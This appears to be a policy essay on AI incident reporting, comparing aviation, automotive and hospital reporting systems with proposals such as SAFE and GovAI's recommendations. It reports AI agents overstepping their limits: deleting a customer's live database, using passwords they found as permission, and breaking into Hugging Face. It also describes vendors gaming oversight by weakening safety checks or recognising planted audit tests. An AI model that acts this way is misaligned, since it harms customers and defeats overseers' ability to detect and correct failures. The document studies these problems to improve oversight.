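Random audits work well if the auditor samples the alarms that the vendor dismissed rather than all runs. In the earlier example of 10 million runs a day with 100 incidents, an auditor who read 50 random runs would have about a one in 2,000 chance of seeing any incident. If the vendor had dismissed 2,000 alarms as below the threshold, and 100 of those decisions were wrong, an auditor who read 50 random dismissed alarms would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. This catches low estimates and convenient reclassifications, but not incidents that the trigger never flagged.

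Auditors could test the trigger itself by planting simulated incidents in ordinary-looking accounts. The pollution cases show how such tests can fail. If auditors arrive on a published schedule, the vendor can make its trigger more sensitive for the day, and if the planted incidents all look alike, its software can learn to recognize them. Unannounced tests that resemble real customers' work would cost more but give auditors much more information about how the trigger normally behaves.

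Near-miss reporting gives companies less reason to keep an incident just under a reporting threshold, because the event gets reported anyway. The two senators want NHTSA to collect reports of several kinds of incidents that don't involve a crash, including traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles. NHTSA objects to the burden of near-miss reporting. The disengagement reports also show the risk of letting companies decide for themselves which near misses to count.

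Software could count some of these events by a fixed rule, so no one at the company would have to decide whether they were serious. A robotaxi's log can show that it ran a red light, and a harness can count each time a safety check blocked a deletion. But a vendor might weaken the safety check so that it blocked fewer deletions, which would lower the near-miss count while making the product more dangerous. The regulator would therefore have to compare the near-miss count with the results of planted tests and with customers' losses, and be suspicious if near misses fell while losses didn't.

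## Who should receive the reports, and should reporting protect the company?

Reports of serious incidents should go to a regulator that can order a fix, and reports of near misses should go to a neutral body that can't punish anyone. One office could receive both, but companies would probably tell it less. It is harder to decide whether to protect companies that report, because the best support for protection comes from aviation, where pilots have much less control over the evidence of an incident than an AI developer does.

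### Three possible recipients

Suppose the harness detects that the dental clinics' agent has deleted a live database, and notifies only the harness vendor. The vendor has the full trace and could change the harness within days so that it requires approval before deleting anything recent. But other vendors' agents may also treat a working password as permission, and those vendors would not learn about the incident.

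A neutral body that received notices from every vendor could spot the habit and warn them all, but it couldn't make any of them act. A regulator with the right powers could order the vendor to fix every copy of the harness, as NHTSA can order a recall, and fine it for ignoring twenty earlier notices. Knowing this, the vendor might write the trigger so that it reports fewer incidents.

| Recipient | Best use | Main weakness | Example |
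|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Forcing fixes and punishing concealment | Companies have reason to disclose as little as they can | NHTSA under the Order |
| Neutral body | Finding patterns in near misses and minor incidents | It can only recommend | NASA's system for aviation |
| Developer alone | Fixing its own product quickly, with the full trace | Nobody else learns, and the developer can do nothing | Most AI agents today |

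The companies closest to users hear the most complaints. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent and a government agency 10 percent. An authority that relied on complaints about AI agents would miss most of them unless companies had to pass them on.

Developers can also share what they learn with each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are piloting it. They share information about threats to their models, flaws such as jailbreaks, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological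 weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

The forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear. The clinics' deletion would probably be too ordinary for the agreement, which is meant for the most serious risks.

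### Why punishment and learning need different systems

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems and use them to hold companies to account. Agencies without enforcement powers tend to run non-punitive systems meant for learning. Few systems serve both purposes. A regulator needs a company's name, a deadline and a penalty to punish it, but investigators trying to learn from a mistake need people to volunteer details that could get them fired or sued.

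In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports, though they might not act as they said. Fear of lawsuits can also reduce what companies record. Some deliberately document less when they expect lawyers to read it, and an AI developer could do the same by keeping shorter traces.

But punishment has also worked. Wei and Heim describe a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. These laws cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent, a further sign of deterrence.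 A confidential system without penalties probably could not have achieved this.

Regulators, too, may avoid asking for more reports, because a large number of incidents can make it look as though they have failed. An agency that doesn't regulate the industry has less reason to avoid reports.

Wei and Heim therefore suggest several systems, each with a single goal. The neutral system would receive far more reports. In a hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm, so a regulator that received only reports of major harm would have missed more than 99 percent of the incidents.

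### Pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation, but since the 1970s pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and has no power to punish them.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes mistakenly flying through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. The controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction and he thought he had permission to enter. Nothing happened. The incident was still worth reporting because the same misunderstanding could put another pilot in the path of an airliner.

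A pilot reports by filling in a form, and NASA returns a dated slip as proof of filing. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and put the account in a database that anyone can search.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. First, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the FAA from using a report, "or information derived therefrom", to take action against anyone. Second, if the FAA hears about the violation from someone else, such as the controller, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or license suspension. The waiver applies only if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

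Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use the system heavily. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the program's safety bulletin, reports that the monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000 and the total is over 2.3 million. These numbers are good evidence that people trust the system, but little evidence of whether flying has become safer, since more flights or an easier form would also raise the count. Wei and Heim credit the program with revealing hazards that no other source had, but nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented.

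The same design failed on the railroads. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for rail, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality aren't enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

The AI industry may resemble rail more than aviation. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, that their products cause many different kinds of harm, and that the industry has almost no labor unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs.

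Aviation reporting also differs in who gets the protection, since NASA's reports come from individuals and not from businesses, according to its paperwork filing. An engineer who notices that her company's trigger misses half of all deletions is in much the same position as a pilot who reports to NASA, but her company is not. Aviation's experience therefore supports protecting employees who report more than it supports protecting their employers.

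### Flight data with conditions attached

The Flight Operational Quality Assurance program is a better aviation precedent for telemetry than NASA's reporting system, which depends mainly on what people write. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the industry's new reporting scheme for agents follows NASA's system, in which investigators can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Programs* defines such a program as the routine collection and analysis of digital flight data. An airline's software might compare every landing with a set of limits and flag any approach that was too fast, even if the crew didn't notice or admit it. One fast approach may mean very little, but if many crews come in too fast at the same runway, the procedure for that runway may be at fault.

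These programs are voluntary, and an airline can run one without asking the FAA, but it needs the FAA's approval to get legal protection. FAA (2004) describes programs that identify and correct safety problems, so an airline can't expect approval just for storing data.

Under FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency won't use data from an approved program to take action against the airline or its employees, except over crimes or deliberate acts. The FAA's 2000 proposal for the rule would have required participating airlines to submit aggregate data, which the agency could use to track trends and write new safety rules. Under FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), the agency also keeps the information it receives confidential.

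This is a closer match for AI than NASA's system because it protects a company, and the company has to look for problems to earn the protection. A harness vendor could submit its trigger for approval, let auditors test it with planted incidents, and send the authority monthly counts. In return, the authority would not fine the vendor for incidents the trigger revealed, so the vendor would have less reason to avoid looking for them.

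The FAA can offer generous protection for reporting because it has other ways to learn about dangerous flying. An AI authority would have far fewer. It would also need a way to publish what it learned, because a blanket ban on disclosure would leave outsiders with even less information than Tesla's redacted crash reports provide.

### China's live feed

The Chinese government receives data from electric vehicles continuously, not only after an incident. Under a 2016 national standard, GB/T 32960, the cars send readings such as speed, location and battery temperature to the manufacturer at least every 30 seconds, and the manufacturer forwards them to government platforms. If a car raises the most serious kind of alarm, it also sends second-by-second readings from the 30 seconds before and after.

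The Associated Press reported in 2018 that more than 200 manufacturers, including Tesla, Volkswagen and General Motors, were supplying this data, and that the national center in Beijing was receiving it from 1.1 million vehicles. China now has tens of millions of electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles, so the platform is probably far larger today. Officials said they used the data to improve safety, plan infrastructure and catch companies that cheated on subsidies. A continuous feed helps catch subsidy fraud because a car that was never built sends no driving data.

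The Associated Press also found that drivers generally didn't know their cars were reporting their location to the government. A month of locations shows where someone lives, works and sleeps, and the platform collects them from every driver to find a few faulty batteries. Readings taken every 30 seconds can show a battery slowly overheating, but they can miss a whole crash unless an alarm triggers the detailed recording. Because the data passes through the manufacturer, the government still depends on the manufacturer not to alter it.

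The equivalent for AI would be to send an authority every agent's trace. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million runs a day, even the basic record came to 512 gigabytes a day, nearly all of it about people whose agents had done nothing wrong. A company would find it much harder to withhold an incident from such a feed. But the authority would have to find the incident itself, and it would face the same false alarms as the developer while knowing less about the product.

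### What SAFE would ask of its members

The Open Secure AI Alliance published its proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the voluntary scheme mentioned earlier that would count unauthorized access regardless of intent, on August 4, 2026. The alliance had formed on July 27, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins four days later. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, itself a recent victim, led the drafting.

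Members would report three kinds of event:

- An AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorization.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

They would also report certain near misses. In each case, they would preserve the evidence. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) says this includes prompts, traces, tool calls, credentials, approvals, software versions and a complete timeline. That is close to the full trace that someone investigating the clinics' deletion would want.

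| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on the fix |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which adds that security, legal and investigative constraints could limit the 30-day report. OpenAI was late to warn the Australian government and Google was late to disclose Gemini's break-ins, and these deadlines would have sped up both.

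But the scheme would not have bound either company. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance. A scheme for sharing lessons about rogue agents is much less useful if the companies with the most public incidents don't take part.

The proposed SAFE working group would look for control failures that recur across its members and recommend remedies. After an agent reached a real system by mistake, for example, SAFE might recommend blocking all network connections except those on an approved list. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

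Accascina thinks NASA's system worked because a public body with no commercial stake ran it, and that the proposal leaves this out. He would keep the reports confidential and make the lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the affected company can review. This seems right. If the lessons go only to members, a small vendor outside the alliance won't learn that agents misuse passwords they find, and will keep selling a harness that lets them.

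SAFE also has no formal safe harbor, which is a legal promise that an incident report won't be used to punish whoever filed it. The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat information to be enough without one. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies that had already joined were the least likely to object.

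SAFE doesn't appear to be operating yet. It was still a proposal on September 2, when the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a current request for comments. Even if SAFE were running, it would probably miss the deletion that affected the clinics, because the agent destroyed its own customer's data and didn't break into anyone else's system or leak anything.

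### Combining the channels

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, published a brief on the state and EU reporting laws in September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
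4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent was involved.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would close the gaps that kept the Hugging Face break-in outside California's law. The third addresses a weakness in Europe, where OpenAI notified the AI Office but no rule required an outside investigation. The seventh matters as much, because a report achieves little if it doesn't lead to a fix. None of the seven would make an agent report automatically, but a duty to preserve specified data would supply much of what automatic reporting needs.

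The Frontier Model Forum instead wants to leave near misses to voluntary sharing, because broad reporting requirements could bury the serious reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It also warns that companies will share less if telling a colleague at another company can create a legal duty to report. The forum's members would bear the burden of a mandate, so they have an interest in this argument, but the aviation and hospital evidence gives it some support. Near-miss systems in other industries are mostly voluntary, and Wei and Heim find a consensus that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished.

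A mandate could partly answer this objection by requiring companies to report near misses without penalty, having software count them by a fixed rule where possible, and sending the reports to the neutral body.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs, because each has gaps that the others can fill. A mandate covers only what lawmakers thought to include, while voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. The report, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also recommends a federal framework with common standards, an independent board to investigate major incidents, and more work on collecting data automatically.

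A system with several reporting channels can easily become disorganized. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model. Someone who sees an oil spill or a rail accident reports it there once, and the center passes the report to the right agency.

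An AI version could receive every notice at a single address, forward those above a legal threshold to the regulator, and keep the rest for confidential study. The forwarding rule would have to be public and fixed in advance, as aviation's rule is for the accidents and crimes it excludes. If staff could forward any notice that shocked them, companies would treat the whole office as a regulator.

The workload looks manageable if the triggers are good. The developer in the earlier example, whose strictest trigger produced 158 notices a day, would send about 4,700 a month, nearly half of what NASA's system now receives from all of American aviation. Ten such developers would overwhelm an office of that size unless it grouped similar notices and read only a sample from each group.

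### Would a safe harbor make companies more candid?

A company that already knows about an incident has to weigh the cost of reporting it against the risk of getting caught hiding it. Let R be the penalty if it reports, H the penalty if it hides the incident and the regulator finds out, and q the chance of that happening. If penalties are its only concern, the company reports when

R < q × H

A safe harbor lowers R. But a legislature could also raise H, or raise q with independent records and telemetry sent to the authority. The figures below are invented:

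| Policy | Penalty if reported (R) | Chance of discovery (q) | Penalty if hidden (H) | Expected cost of hiding | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fine either way | $1 million | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | No |
| Safe harbor | $0 | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Heavier fine for hiding | $1 million | 10% | $12 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Better independent records | $1 million | 60% | $2 million | $1.2 million | Yes |

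Now suppose the company could have prevented the incident by spending $300,000 on a better permission check. If the fine is the same whether or not it reports, the company would hide the incident, at an expected cost of $100,000, so it skips the check. With the safe harbor, it expects to pay nothing, so it also skips the check. Under either of the last two policies, an incident costs $1 million, so the check is worth buying. The serious version of the complaint that safe harbors shield negligence is that the company has no reason to be careful, even though the regulator gets a report.

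The model assumes that the company knows about the incident, but fines of $1 million per incident give it a strong reason not to find out. Fines work best on incidents that outsiders would notice anyway, and protection works best on those that only the company could detect, such as an agent that reads a private file and leaves no trace outside the harness. If telemetry goes straight to an authority, the company can't hide an event once the trigger has fired, so there is no need to offer it protection in exchange for disclosure. The company must still set the trigger honestly, and the flight-data rule offers protection in exchange for roughly that.

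A reader's comment under Accascina's article raises another difficulty. Controllers and radar operators can see a plane in the wrong place without any report, whereas the public often learns of an AI incident only when the developer chooses to disclose it. So although the FAA is banned from using information "derived" from a report, it can often prove the violation some other way. An AI developer, however, may hold all the evidence. If the same ban applied, a developer that had ignored a known defect could make its own trace unusable against it by sending a notice within minutes.

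An AI safe harbor should therefore protect the notice but not the trace, which investigators could still obtain through a separate legal step. This weakens the protection, since the regulator would know from the notice where to look. A waiver of penalties with conditions like the pilots' would help an honest company more. The harness vendor might avoid a fine for the deletion of the clinics' data if it reported promptly, hadn't acted deliberately, and fixed the fault. If it left the fault in place and another customer lost its invoices three months later, the waiver would not cover the second incident.

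The waiver should cover only the regulator's penalties. The clinics lost money and never agreed to excuse anyone, so they should still be able to sue. This would disappoint many companies, because lawsuits and bad publicity can cost them far more than fines. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* goes further and suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. Protecting the act of reporting is reasonable, but a statute would have to clearly separate liability for reporting from liability for the incident itself.

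The same paper also suggests a way to reward reporting without granting immunity. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined a voluntary framework and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. OpenAI could afford the deposit more easily than a small harness vendor could, so the amount would have to depend on a company's size.

Companies sometimes report incidents without immunity. Anthropic told the government about the 20 visa applications though probably no AI law required it to, and OpenAI notified the EU about an incident that arguably fell outside the legal definition. But both incidents involved outsiders who might have spoken up first, so they are weak evidence of how companies treat incidents that no outsider can see.

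GovAI's suggestion to pilot safe harbors is sensible because a pilot could measure whether they make vendors more candid. The authority would plant simulated incidents at participating vendors and count how many they reported before and after the protection began. Suppose vendors reported 40 of 100 at first and 70 of 100 afterward, while similar vendors without protection stayed near 40. That would be good evidence that the safe harbor had made vendors somewhat more candid. A rise in the total number of reports would be much weaker evidence, since a company can earn a reputation for openness by reporting many trivial incidents. The authority would also have to check whether losses rose among the protected vendors' customers, which would suggest that the vendors had become less careful.
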